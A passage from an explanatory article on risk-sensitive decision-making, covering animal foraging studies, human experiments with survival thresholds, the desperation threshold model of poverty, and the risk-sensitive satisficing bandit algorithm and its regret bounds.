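or about 80 per cent. The chance that a remembered 5 seems larger than a remembered 7 is about 28 per cent, because the memory of 7 is so vague. The bird recalls 3 and 7 equally often, so it chooses the sure amount about 54 per cent of the time, which is the average of the two. It is therefore slightly risk-averse whether it is hungry or full.

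The theory also gives the gamble's certainty equivalent. For equal chances of a or b, the bird is indifferent to a sure amount x when

(x − a)/√(x² + a²) = (b − x)/√(x² + b²).

The solution is x = √(ab), the geometric mean. For 3 and 7 it is about 4.6, less than the ordinary mean of 5. The geometric mean of two different amounts is always below their ordinary mean, so the theory predicts risk aversion whenever two amounts of food are equally likely.

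Waiting times give the opposite result because animals prefer shorter waits. To a bird, an even chance of waiting 3 or 7 seconds is as good as a sure wait of 4.6 seconds, so it prefers the gamble to a sure wait of 5. The bird is therefore risk-seeking about delays, without any change in how it remembers or chooses.

Scalar utility theory explains a difference that the energy budget rule leaves unclear. According to Bateson, animals usually avoid variable amounts of food but almost always prefer variable delays. In one experiment, birds could wait 20 seconds for food or take an even chance of waiting 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. They chose the variable delay more often, although it averaged 31.5 seconds. The theory predicts this choice because the variable delay is as good as a fixed wait of 12.3 seconds.

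Animals would show the same preference if they averaged the rate of gain from each meal instead of the waiting time. A meal after 2.5 seconds gives 0.4 meals per second, and one after 60.5 seconds gives about 0.017. These rates average to one meal every 4.8 seconds. This explanation, which biologists call short-term rate maximising, also predicts that animals will dislike variable amounts if larger portions take longer to eat. Bateson reports that starlings' choices between delays support it quantitatively as well as in direction. A preference for variable delays is therefore not evidence for scalar utility theory in particular.

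### Findings that scalar utility theory does not predict

Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies in which animals or people were risk-seeking when the two amounts in the gamble were equally likely. The species include pigeons, rats, Siberian jays, gorillas, orangutans and rhesus macaques. Scalar utility theory predicts risk aversion in all these cases. In another experiment, monkeys went from risk-seeking to risk-averse as the mean of both options rose. Scalar utility theory cannot produce that switch, though an S-shaped value function could.

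Even when the theory predicts the right preference, it can predict one that is too weak. The curve Caraco fitted to the choices of the well-fed juncos implies that they chose a sure three seeds over a gamble between none and six about 87 per cent of the time. The version of the theory with one memory per option predicts at most 60 per cent, whatever the value of γ.

Houston and Rosenström found the same problem in an experiment with pigeons, which chose between two variable delays with different means. Each delay was equally likely to be half or one and a half times its mean. On a quarter of trials, even a bird with a nearly perfect memory would recall the worse option's short delay and the better option's long one, and it would choose the worse option if that made it seem quicker. The theory therefore predicted that the pigeons would choose the worse option on 25 per cent of trials, but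 they rarely did.

The theory's predictions about delays also depend on the odds. If the longer delay has a 75 per cent chance and the animal's memory is accurate enough, the theory predicts that the animal will avoid the variable option. The claim that animals dislike variable amounts and like variable delays therefore follows from the theory only in special cases, such as when two outcomes are equally likely.

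Lim and colleagues add that an animal that chose as the theory predicts could get less food. For example, an even chance of 3 or 7.5 pellets has a mean of 5.25 but a geometric mean of about 4.7, so a starling would tend to prefer a sure 5. If fitness rises in proportion to food, as the theory assumes, natural selection should work against this mistake.

Lim and colleagues also compared the two theories on the same 35 experiments. Eight found consistent risk aversion, as scalar utility theory predicts, 11 found some and 16 found none. Ten of the 35 found the switch predicted by the energy budget rule. Kacelnik and El Mouden had cited 22 other studies that mostly found risk aversion, but the researchers who ran them had not varied the animals' energy budgets. Both theories predict that well-fed animals avoid risk, so these studies are not evidence for one theory over the other.

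The theories can also be combined. Natural selection may determine whether a hungry animal should gamble, while imprecise memory limits how well it can tell the options apart. Shafir's results give some support to this combination.

Neither theory explains why small changes in procedure can have such large effects. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a reward might or might not be under a single cup, but risk-seeking when it was under one of several cups, even though the odds were the same. Rhesus macaques often seek risk in laboratory tasks, but Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019), in *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*, found that they avoided risk when they could move around.

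Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, attribute the monkeys' risk-seeking to the laboratory tasks, which offer very small rewards, present many gambles in quick succession and have the monkeys learn from experience. Xu and Kralik, however, found that macaques sought risk under a variety of procedures.

### Lizards and rats

Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, tested 46 *Psammophilus dorsalis* lizards from rocky, semi-arid parts of southern India. One covered dish always held two mealworms, and the other held either none or four, with equal chances. The lizards learned to associate each dish with a colour. Then 24 lizards had two trials every day, while the other 22 had two trials every third day and no food in between. Each lizard had 28 trials.

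The lizards with daily trials chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times, so about 42 per cent of their choices went to the variable dish. Those that went hungry between trials chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times, which raised the variable dish's share to about 57 per cent. The preference switched as predicted, but much less strongly than in the juncos. The average lizard also made no choice in more than a third of its trials.

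It is also unclear whether the hungry lizards were below their energy requirement. Both groups ate similar numbers of mealworms during the tests, but the hungry group ate them over about 40 days and the other group over 14. Even so, their average changes in body weight did not differ significantly. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets, and reptiles have low metabolic rates and can store a lot of fat. The result shows that hunger can change a lizard's attitude to outcome risk, but it is weak evidence that this change helps the lizard survive.

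Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, let four rats collect sugar pellets in one feeding area for as long as they liked and then walk through a corridor to another. Doors kept the rats in the corridor for 5 seconds in some sessions, which made the environment richer, and 30 seconds in others, which made it poorer. In the standard schedule, pellets arrived one at a time at a falling rate. The risky schedule left out a random half of the deliveries and doubled the rest, so the average rate was the same.

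The rats earned an average of 70 pellets per session with the short delay and 61 with the long one. With the short delay, they spent less time in risky areas than in standard ones. With the long delay, they spent about the same time in both. So they became less risk-averse when food was harder to get, but not risk-seeking.

Garcia and Wikenheiser describe this as contrary to the energy budget rule, although they also explain that, under the rule, animals should tolerate more risk in lean environments. The change went in that direction but was only half of the predicted switch. The experiment is not a strong test, because the sessions differed by about a third of a gram of food and the researchers gave the rats extra food each day to keep them at 85 to 90 per cent of their normal weight. The risky schedule also made both the size and the timing of rewards more variable. If rats dislike variable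 amounts but like variable delays, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

### Animals that gamble more when they have plenty

Some animals shift in the opposite direction to the rule. Andrews, Nettle and colleagues (2018), in *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, offered starlings a choice between two pellets for certain and a gamble that gave one pellet two thirds of the time and four pellets otherwise. Among the 26 birds analysed, those that gained more weight during the experiment chose the gamble more often. For a bird that would otherwise gamble half the time, a typical difference in weight gain corresponded to gambling about 55 per cent of the time.

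An older study found the reverse. Starlings that were less skilled at using the food hopper, and so got less food, gambled more than skilled ones. Both findings are correlations across individual birds, so they cannot show that weight or food intake caused the difference in gambling.

Thirst allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can measure it in the same animal as it drinks. Yamada and colleagues (2013) let macaques choose between guaranteed and risky amounts to drink, and used blood tests to measure how dehydrated they were. According to Salon's *Monkeys understand basic forms of wealth* (2013), the monkeys were slightly averse to risk overall, and more so when thirsty.

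If the monkeys' reference point were the amount of water they needed, the energy budget rule would predict that they take more risks when thirsty, which is the opposite of what they did. But unlike a bird in winter, they had no deadline for reaching that amount. Caution when reserves are low fits models in which an animal can die at any time. Investors who take larger risks as they grow richer show a similar pattern.

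The effect of drinking also appears in monkeys that already like risk. In *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys Measured in a Single-Option Response Task*, two monkeys became more risk-seeking as their rewards accumulated during a session, and a third became less risk-averse. The monkeys' recent wins and losses had little influence on their choices and did not explain the change.

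## What people choose when they need a minimum

Experiments with people can set an exact minimum, whereas nobody knows exactly how many seeds a junco needs. Typically, the participant chooses repeatedly between a steady option and a variable one, and earns money only if the total reaches a set requirement. Du Buisson de Courson (2026) lists nine such studies in the thesis *The desperation threshold*. In one of the first, from 2001, Pietras and Hackenberg had three American adults press buttons for points. The participants favoured the button with a fixed yield when it would meet the requirement, and the risky one when it would not.

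Mishra and Lalumière (2010), in *You can't always get what you want*, tested the same idea on a larger group. In a computer game, 115 Canadian students picked apples from trees with the same average yield but different variances. Students who gathered enough apples to "survive the week" earned $2. Du Buisson de Courson reports that the more likely the low-variance tree was to leave students short, the more likely they were to choose the high-variance one.

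### Drawing balls from a known or an unknown box

In *When and why do people avoid unknown probabilities in decisions under uncertainty?*, Rode, Cosmides and colleagues (1999) gave 31 Californian students a choice between two boxes of 100 black and white balls. The students knew how many black balls the first box held. For the second, the experimenter would pick one of the 101 possible mixtures at random. A student would draw ten times from the chosen box, replacing the ball each time. Students who drew a minimum number of black balls would go on to a final draw, which gave them an even chance of winning $20.

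When the known box was half black, ten draws from either box gave an average of five black balls. Totals from the unknown box varied about twice as much, with a standard deviation of 3.2 balls against 1.6 for the known box, because every total from 0 to 10 was about equally likely with the unknown box.

| Black balls needed | Chance with known box | Chance with unknown box | Students choosing known box |
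|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 97% |
| 4 | 83% | 64% | 94% |
| 5 | 62% | 55% | 78% |
| 6 | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| 7 | 17% | 37% | 33% |

The students' preferences shifted as predicted, but they played safe more consistently than they gambled. When they needed seven balls, a third of them still chose the known box, even though the unknown box was twice as likely to provide enough.

Each student also faced 15 problems in which the known box held 30, 60 or 70 black balls. Across all 20 problems, the difference between the two boxes' chances of success accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the share of students choosing each box. The fitted line implies that about 58 per cent would pick the known box if the chances were equal, so some dislike of unknown odds remained.

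The unknown box combines two things that the students might dislike, a wide spread of totals and an unknown mixture. Rode and colleagues separated them in another experiment, with 34 high-school students in Potsdam. One option was to draw ten balls from a box that was equally likely to be all black or all white. Each black ball paid 10 marks, so the total would be either 100 marks or nothing. The other option was a box with an unknown mixture that changed after every draw, which made a total near 50 marks much more likely. Of the 34 students, 25 chose the unknown mixture. When 20 other students chose between an unknown mixture and a box that was half black, 14 chose the half-black box. The spread of totals therefore seems to have mattered more to these students than not knowing the mixture.

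### What the imposed requirement shows

These experiments are a weaker test of attitudes to risk than they seem. In the Californian experiment, students who met the requirement all got the same chance of winning $20, and the rest got nothing. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose the box with the better chance of meeting the requirement, whatever the shape of their value function. Prospect theory also predicts this choice if people treat the task as one gamble for $20. The results show that people can judge roughly which option is more likely to reach a threshold, and that they act on that judgment.

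In 2012, Mishra and colleagues varied the requirement and the wording separately to compare their effects. Participants took more risks when the safer option would leave them short, and also when the experimenters described the outcomes as losses instead of gains. According to Du Buisson de Courson, need had a considerably larger effect than wording. The two rules can therefore operate in the same person, and a clear requirement can outweigh the reference point that the wording suggests.

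A competitor's score may work less well as a reference point than a payment requirement. Deditius-Island and colleagues (2007), in *Sex differences in risk sensitivity under positive and negative budgets*, had 235 American students play against a fictitious rival who was always ahead or always behind. Both sexes favoured the fixed option when ahead, but only the men favoured the variable one when behind.

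The nine studies agree almost completely, though five had 15 participants or fewer, each making many choices. Du Buisson de Courson also warns that the search for studies was informal and probably favoured supportive ones.

### When nobody sets a requirement

Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues asked in *Foraging in a non-foraging task* (2024) whether people adjust their risk-taking in the same way when they have no minimum to reach. On each trial, Japanese volunteers could take 10 points for certain or gamble on a larger number of points at stated odds. The chance of winning the gamble ranged from 20 to 60 per cent in a poor environment, 40 to 60 per cent in an intermediate one, and 40 to 80 per cent in a rich one. The volunteers did not know that the environments differed, and all received 50 yen regardless of their score.

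The theory under test was fitness maximisation, the idea that people choose as if they were trying to survive and not to collect the most points on average. To derive its predictions, Mochizuki and colleagues simulated players who needed 850, 1,000 or 1,150 points after 60 trials. The simulated players valued a chance p of winning m points at

mp − α × m²p(1 − p).

The first term is the gamble's mean and m²p(1 − p) is its variance, so α measures risk aversion, and a negative α means risk-seeking. An α of zero always maximizes average points. To have the best chance of surviving, a player should have a lower α when the environment is poorer or the requirement is higher, and a negative α in the worst conditions.

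The next table shows how often the volunteers gambled, counting only gambles that appeared in every environment. The first experiment had 244 volunteers and two blocks of trials, and the second had 282 volunteers and three blocks.

| Order of environments | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, rich | 66% | 57% | – |
| Rich, poor | 51% | 56% | – |
| Intermediate, poor, intermediate | 58% | 58% | 58% |
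| Intermediate, rich, intermediate | 60% | 53% | 54% |

In the first experiment, people gambled more in the poor environment than in the rich one, and those who started in the poor environment gambled more throughout. Both results fit the theory. But in the second experiment, the poor environment did not change the rate of gambling, while the rich one lowered it. The rate fell significantly more in the group that had been through the rich environment, but the two groups' rates in the last block did not differ significantly.

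The volunteers also never became risk-seeking on average, only less risk-averse when conditions were poor. In the first block of the first experiment, the estimated α was 0.0159 in the poor environment and 0.0200 in the rich one. With these values, an even chance of 25 points is worth 10.02 points in the poor environment, slightly more than the sure 10 points, and 9.38 in the rich one, slightly less.

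Mochizuki and colleagues' main argument against ordinary utility maximisation was that someone with fixed preferences should treat the same gamble the same way in every environment. They also used the Bayesian information criterion to compare regressions that predicted each choice. This criterion is lower for models that fit better after a penalty for extra variables. They did not fit a survival rule directly to people's choices.

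| Variables in the regression | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble's mean and risk | 17,094 | 29,204 |
| The same, plus previous trial and accumulated points | 16,819 | 28,217 |
| The same, plus comparison with present and past odds | 16,299 | 27,756 |

The full model did best. The correlation over time between the real choices and those simulated from its main variables was 0.71 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second. Without the comparisons between odds, the correlations were negative.

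But accumulated points, the variable closest to the theory, mattered least. A forager's remaining need depends on what it has already gathered, and people did gamble slightly less as they earned more points. Yet leaving this variable out of the simulation hardly changed the pattern. The variables that mattered were how a gamble's odds compared with the average odds in the present environment, and how that average compared with the previous one. People may like a 50 per cent chance after a run of 40 per cent chances and dislike it after a run of 60 per cent ones, even if they need nothing. Mochizuki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models in which people's valuations adapt to recent offers and could not measure anyone's needs.

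### The desperation threshold

Outside the laboratory, research on poverty seems contradictory. Among 17,000 Swedes, those with less money were less likely to invest their savings in risky assets. In the United States, adults in the poorest 1 per cent of postal areas with lotteries spend an average of $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1 per cent. Buying lottery tickets is weak evidence of desperation, because people also tend to overweight small chances. But other studies have also found that poor people take more risks.

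De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, proposed a model that allows for both findings. It assumes what they call a desperation threshold, a level of resources below which a person cannot subsist and take part in society. In the model, people just above the threshold avoid risk because a loss would deprive them of something essential, while people below it take risks because they have little left to lose and a win might lift them over it.

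This model applies the bird's threshold to human needs, which requires a reason for human welfare to change so abruptly. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, argue that partly meeting some basic needs is not enough. For example, a tenant who pays 90 per cent of the rent can still lose the home. Below the threshold, welfare payments or the option of defaulting on a debt may prevent further losses from making things much worse.

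De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, used a value function with a steep rise at the threshold. If x is the amount by which resources exceed the threshold,

V(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + x/50 when x is above zero,

V(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) when x is zero or less.

The first term rises steeply near the threshold and is almost flat far from it. The second gives people above the threshold a small, steady benefit from extra money. If x is in hundreds of euros, an even chance of €800 or nothing has the following certainty equivalents, to the nearest €5.

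| Present resources | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| €700 below the threshold | €650 |
| €400 below | €415 |
| At the threshold | €140 |
| €200 above | €195 |
| €1,000 above | €400 |

The gamble's mean is €400. Someone €700 below the threshold would refuse a sure €600 and gamble, because €600 would still leave them short. Someone at the threshold would accept a sure €150 instead of the gamble. Someone well above it is almost indifferent to risk. People switch from seeking risk to avoiding it at about €400 below the threshold, rather than at the threshold itself, because the gamble can only add money and someone €400 below can reach the threshold by taking a sure €400.

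The relation between resources and risk-taking is thus roughly V-shaped. A study comparing comfortable people with those just getting by will find that poorer people are more cautious, while a study that includes many people below the threshold may find the opposite. A researcher who fits a straight line to the whole range could miss the pattern.

Some older studies found this pattern. Among 11,000 Americans over 50, the poorest and richest fifths were the most willing to take large hypothetical risks with their income. Kunreuther and Wright compared farmers in twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South, who could grow food or a riskier cash crop. Farmers with medium-sized farms planted a smaller share of cash crops than those with large farms or the smallest farms. The cash crop often had a higher average return, so farmers with the smallest farms were not necessarily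 risk-seeking in the strict sense.

The model also predicts that poor people will differ more from one another in the risks they take than rich people do. Two people with the same low income may be on opposite sides of the threshold because one pays more rent, and the same person may cross it from month to month. These small differences hardly matter to rich people.

### A year of surveys in Britain and France

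De Courson and colleagues tested both predictions on 232 French and 240 British adults, who each completed about ten monthly surveys between September 2022 and August 2023. The sample had a larger share of people on low incomes than the general population, which helps because the test needs people below the threshold.

The researchers measured resources in two ways. For the objective measure, they compared a household's monthly income with its spending on housing, water, energy and local taxes. For the subjective measure, participants rated their risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work. The two measures were only modestly correlated, at 0.27.

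To measure risk-taking, the survey offered seven hypothetical choices between an even chance of €800 and a sure amount, which rose from €100 to €700 in steps of €100. A risk-neutral person would gamble three or four times. Participants gambled 2.3 times on average, so most were risk-averse.

| Answers | Never gambled | Gambled more than four times |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,882 | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Poorest 5%, objective measure | 34.7% | 8.4% |
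| Poorest 5%, subjective measure | 23.7% | 12.0% |

People who never gambled preferred as little as €100 to a 50 per cent chance of €800, while those who gambled more than four times turned down at least €500. Both extremes were more common among the poorest, although the rise from 6.0 to 8.4 per cent could be due to chance. The variance in risk-taking was 37 per cent higher among the poorest on the objective measure and 44 per cent higher on the subjective one. People who never gambled still outnumbered those who gambled most, by about four to one on the first measure and two to one on the second.

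The evidence for a V is weaker. De Courson and colleagues first fitted smooth curves, but a straight line fitted best on the objective measure, and a curve was not significantly better than a line on the subjective measure. They then fitted two straight lines that met at a point. On the subjective measure, risk-taking fell as resources rose to that point and increased after it. Both slopes were statistically significant, and the first was 19 times as steep as the second. On the objective measure, the slope below the meeting point was not significant.

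Another difficulty is that the researchers used the meeting point that best fitted the data as the threshold, rather than setting one in advance. On the subjective measure, only 3.9 per cent of answers, or about 190, lay below it, and many of these may have come from the same people. A point with 11 per cent of answers below it fitted almost as well and also gave a V. On the objective measure, income equal to essential costs would have been a natural threshold, but only 1.6 per cent of answers fell below it. Some of these probably came from people with savings who had an unusually expensive month.

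The subjective measure may have given clearer results because people know their own needs better than a researcher who sees only a month's income and bills. They can take savings and future costs into account. But someone who is anxious for another reason might exaggerate the danger of destitution and also answer questions about gambles differently. De Courson and colleagues accept that this could produce a false link between the two.

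Another possibility is that poorer participants gave more extreme answers. The researchers checked this with questions about receiving money now or later. On the subjective measure, the poorest were more likely to choose only immediate payments but not more likely to choose only delayed ones, so they did not favour extremes in general. But on the objective measure, both extremes were more common among the poorest, and the variance was 44 per cent higher than in the full sample. The greater variation in risk-taking on that measure is therefore weak evidence for a threshold.

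### Does poverty change risk-taking?

Attitudes to risk could also cause poverty, rather than result from it. People who take bad risks may become poor by losing, and very cautious people may stay poor by refusing profitable risks. These two groups would produce the same mixture of bold and cautious people among the poorest, even without a threshold. De Courson and colleagues reply that risk-taking was only moderately stable from month to month, which makes it less likely that a fixed trait explains the whole pattern. An earlier analysis of the same surveys found that people took fewer risks when their own objective resources fell. This suggests that resources affect risk-taking, but it supports only the part of the model that predicts caution.

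Paydays offer a better test of the other half, because they change people's resources on a known schedule. Akesaka and colleagues found that Americans and Japanese who depended on regular payments were more willing to take risks shortly before the money arrived. But the questions involved gambles with lifelong consequences, and a few days' shortage should hardly affect a rational choice about such gambles. Carvalho and colleagues found no difference in risk-taking before and after payday in two groups of Americans with fairly low incomes. After a flood in Australia, homeowners with large losses gambled more than neighbours whose houses had stayed dry, but they may have been trying to recover what they had lost.

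Experimenters can place people below a threshold at random, though only with small stakes. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani and colleagues, 2023), players could work alone, cooperate or steal points from each other at the risk of a fine. They stole more often when they had fewer points than they needed for a small cash bonus. This was true even when the experimenters assigned the starting points, so a stable taste for risk cannot explain it. But stealing offered higher profits as well as higher risk.

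The model is hard to refute with survey data alone. If poorer people take fewer risks, its supporters can say that nobody in the sample was below the threshold, and if poorer people take more risks, they can say that many were below it. Du Buisson de Courson replies that some patterns would still count against the model, such as no relation between income and risk-taking, or risk-taking that peaks at middle incomes. Researchers can also test the model more precisely by asking people whether they can meet their basic needs instead of measuring their income, because risk-taking should increase around the point where people say they cannot.

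Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, have since examined the model's assumptions by surveying 300 British people and interviewing 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most people just above the threshold put safety first, as the model predicts. Cheating, stealing and other risky behaviour appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship without outside support. Many participants could turn to relatives or public services when they ran short of money, so a low income did not necessarily put them below the threshold.

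## How a learning rule explores below its target and settles above it

The threshold models assume that a chooser already knows the mean and spread of every option. Someone who has to learn these faces a further problem, because each trial of one option uses up a chance to try another. Computer scientists call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In its simplest form, a player chooses among several machines, each of which pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The player can learn these probabilities only by playing.

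To exploit is to choose the option that looks best so far, and to explore is to try others in case one of them is better. A player who only exploits can get stuck with a worse option. Suppose one machine pays 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the player tries each once. There is an 8 per cent chance that the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays. The better machine then has a mean of 0, while the worse one's mean will always stay above 0 because it has paid once, so the player never goes back to the better machine.

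Researchers judge a method by its regret, the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. The stuck player loses an average of 0.4 per trial, so regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. Good methods slow this growth greatly, but Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, without prior knowledge of the rewards, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials.

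### A score that depends on the target

Takahashi, Kohno and Uragami (2016), in *Cognitive Satisficing*, proposed RS for problems that offer more options than the learner has trials, where a method that begins by trying everything once cannot work. They called it "reference satisficing" and later changed the name to "risk-sensitive satisficing". The rule gives each option the score

n(E − R),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the option, E is its mean reward so far and R is the aspiration level. The learner always chooses the option with the highest score.

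Suppose rewards can be any amount between 0 and 1, and a learner has tried one option seven times and another twice. The table shows two such cases.

| Aspiration level | Option | Mean reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | tried 7 times | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | tried twice | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | tried 7 times | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | tried twice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With an aspiration level of 0.7, both options fall short, and the learner chooses the one it has rarely tried. With a level of 0.3, both options are good enough, and the learner chooses the familiar one. In each case, the chosen option has the lower mean. Multiplying by n magnifies both shortfalls and surpluses, so more experience with an option counts against it when its mean is below the aspiration level and in its favour when its mean is above.

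Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, interpret the first choice as optimism, since a seldom-tried option might still exceed the target. They interpret the second as pessimism, since an option that has looked good only twice might be inadequate. In their example of exploration, the seldom-tried option also has the higher mean, so a learner that ignored the number of trials would choose it too.

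The preference changes near the point where the options cross the target, but not exactly there. In the first case, the two scores are equal when the target R is 0.68, so a learner with a target of 0.65 would choose the familiar option even though both fall short. In the second case, they are equal when R is 0.32, so a learner with a target of 0.35 would choose the less familiar option even though both are good enough. The choice depends on the options' means as well as the number of trials, and near the target the means can matter more.

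An untried option has a score of 0, so it ranks above every option that has fallen short of the target and below every option that has exceeded it. A learner facing a thousand options tries new ones until one has a positive score, and it can ignore the rest for as long as that option remains satisfactory.

### Why inadequate options drop out

Since n times E is the total reward from an option, the score also equals that total minus nR. Each trial of the option adds the reward it yields to the score and subtracts R. If p is the option's true mean, its score changes by an average of p − R per trial, and the scores of the other options stay the same.

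With a target of 0.6, a machine that pays 40 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per trial, and one that pays 10 per cent of the time loses 0.5. Either may lead for a while after a lucky start, but its score falls until another option overtakes it, and the worse machine's score falls faster. A machine that pays 80 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.2 points per trial, so its lead grows as the learner uses it.

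An ordinary average lacks this property. Each trial changes an option's mean reward by (p − E)/(n + 1) on average, which shrinks towards zero as the estimate becomes accurate. The player who got stuck on the 40 per cent machine stays there because its mean settles near 0.4, giving the player no further reason to leave.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi used the change in the scores to prove that RS eventually chooses only satisfactory options, provided that at least one exists and no option's true mean equals the target exactly. Suppose the learner tried every satisfactory option only a finite number of times. Those options' scores would then stop changing, while the learner kept trying at least one inadequate option forever. The inadequate option's score would fall without limit and eventually drop below a satisfactory option's score, and the learner would have to switch. This contradicts the assumption,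 so the learner must try at least one satisfactory option infinitely many times.

The score of that option rises without limit because its true mean is above the target. An inadequate option's score would fall if the learner kept choosing it, so the learner stops choosing every inadequate option after a finite number of trials.

The proof does not show how long this takes, or that the learner will find the best option. With a target of 0.3, a learner may settle on a machine that pays 40 per cent of the time and never discover one that pays 90 per cent. It then meets its target but earns an average of 0.5 less per trial than it would on the best machine, so its regret grows without limit.

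### When regret stays finite

If the target lies between the true means of the two best options, only the best one is satisfactory, and finding a satisfactory option is the same as finding the best. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi set R halfway between these means, p₁ and p₂, and calculated that regret can never exceed the sum, over all the other options, of

(p₁ − pᵢ) × (1/2 + 4σᵢ²/(p₁ − p₂)²).

Here pᵢ is the true mean of the other option, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its rewards or of the best option's, whichever is larger. The first factor is the loss from choosing the option once, and the second is an upper limit on the expected number of times the learner will choose it.

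For machines that pay 80 and 40 per cent of the time, the target is 0.6 and the limit is 2.6, which is the expected reward lost by choosing the worse machine six or seven times. The limit rises as the machines become harder to tell apart. It is about 50 for machines that pay 51 and 49 per cent of the time, and about 500 for machines that pay 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge in a footnote that the calculation is not fully rigorous. They treat the best option as if it had received nearly all the trials, which is true only in the long run. They also treat the number of trials of each option as fixed and the trials as independent, although the learner chooses each option based on earlier results. The exact limit on regret may therefore be wrong, though regret stayed below it in their simulations.

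A different argument shows, without these approximations, that regret is finite. The best option's score drifts upwards, so it has a lowest point, which is exponentially unlikely to be very low. The learner can choose another option only while that option's score is at least as high as the best option's. That score drifts downwards with use, so the expected number of times the learner chooses the option is finite.

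This does not contradict Lai and Robbins, because their result applies to learners without prior knowledge. RS needs a target between the two best means, which a learner that has not tried the options would not normally have. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call using such a target a kind of "cheating", but point out that the learner still does not know which option is best. The target may also vary, as long as it eventually stays between the two means.

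The requirement becomes more demanding as the number of options grows. If the options' true means are spread at random between 0 and 1, the best two differ by about 0.09 on average when there are ten options, and by about 0.01 when there are a hundred.

Other researchers have studied learners that only need to meet a target. They often use satisficing regret, which adds up how far each chosen option's true mean falls below the target and adds nothing when the mean meets it. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, found that this regret can stay finite if a small chance of an inadequate choice is acceptable, but claimed that it must grow logarithmically otherwise. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) contradicts that claim with an algorithm whose satisficing regret stays finite when the learner is given the target.

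*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) credits Tamatsukuri and Takahashi with the finite result for the case where exactly one option is satisfactory. It also explains why a learner cannot get the same result by testing all the options for a while and then keeping the apparent winner. The winner always has a small chance of being inadequate, and a learner that never reconsiders would then lose something on every later trial. RS avoids this because an inadequate option's score keeps falling even after the learner has chosen it many times.

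### Random search and confidence bounds

The simplest kind of satisficing is to choose at random until some option's mean exceeds the target, then keep that option for as long as its mean stays above the target. Random search tries all the options below the target equally often, whereas RS tries the worse ones less. If the target is 0.65 and two machines pay 50 and 20 per cent of the time, each trial lowers their scores by an average of 0.15 and 0.45 respectively. While both means are below the target, the learner tries the better machine about three times as often.

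Upper-confidence-bound methods (UCB) also favour unfamiliar options, but they do so regardless of any target. UCB1, the simplest, gives each option the score

E + √(2 ln N/n),

where N is the total number of trials. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliarity. It shrinks when the learner tries the option and grows slowly when the learner tries something else. In both cases in the first table, UCB1 prefers the option that the learner has tried only twice, by 1.88 to 1.39 in the first and 2.08 to 1.19 in the second. Since every neglected option's bonus eventually becomes large enough for another trial, UCB1 never stops exploring, and its regret grows logarithmically.

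In 2018, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi compared RS with random search, an improved version of UCB1 called UCB1-Tuned, and a method that makes random choices less and less often. Each of 1,000 simulations had 100 options with randomly chosen probabilities of giving a reward. RS was the quickest to start choosing the best option almost every time. Regret rose rapidly for random search, grew logarithmically for UCB1-Tuned and the method with decreasing random choice, and stayed small for RS.

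The comparison favoured RS, however, because RS and random search both received a target between the two best means, while UCB1-Tuned received no target. The remaining method received the exact difference between those means, and its other setting was tuned for the best results. The simulations show that RS makes much better use of a well-placed target than random search does, but not that RS would beat UCB1-Tuned without one.

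### The target as a starting belief

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, rewrote RS to show how a target that the learner has not yet reached affects its choices. Dividing every score by N and then adding R to each leaves their order unchanged. If ρ is the option's share of all trials, n/N, the result is

(1 − ρ)R + ρE.

Each estimate is a weighted average of the target and the evidence. In the first case in the table, the familiar option has seven ninths of the trials, so its estimate is 2/9 × 0.7 + 7/9 × 0.6, or 0.622. The unfamiliar option has two ninths, so its estimate is 7/9 × 0.7 + 2/9 × 0.4, or 0.633. The unfamiliar option has the higher estimate because the target makes up most of it. In the case with a target of 0.3, the familiar option's estimate is 2/9 × 0.3 + 7/9 × 0.4, or 0.378, and the unfamiliar option's is 7/9 × 0.3 + 2/9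 × 0.6, or 0.367. The unfamiliar option's estimate is now lower because the low target makes up most of it.

A Bayesian learner combines evidence with a prior belief in a similar way. If it starts out expecting a mean of μ, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from m observations, its estimate after n trials is

(mμ + nE)/(m + n).

RS gives the same estimate if μ is R and m is N − n, the number of times the learner has tried the other options. Each trial of another option therefore adds one imaginary observation in which the option being estimated yields exactly the target.

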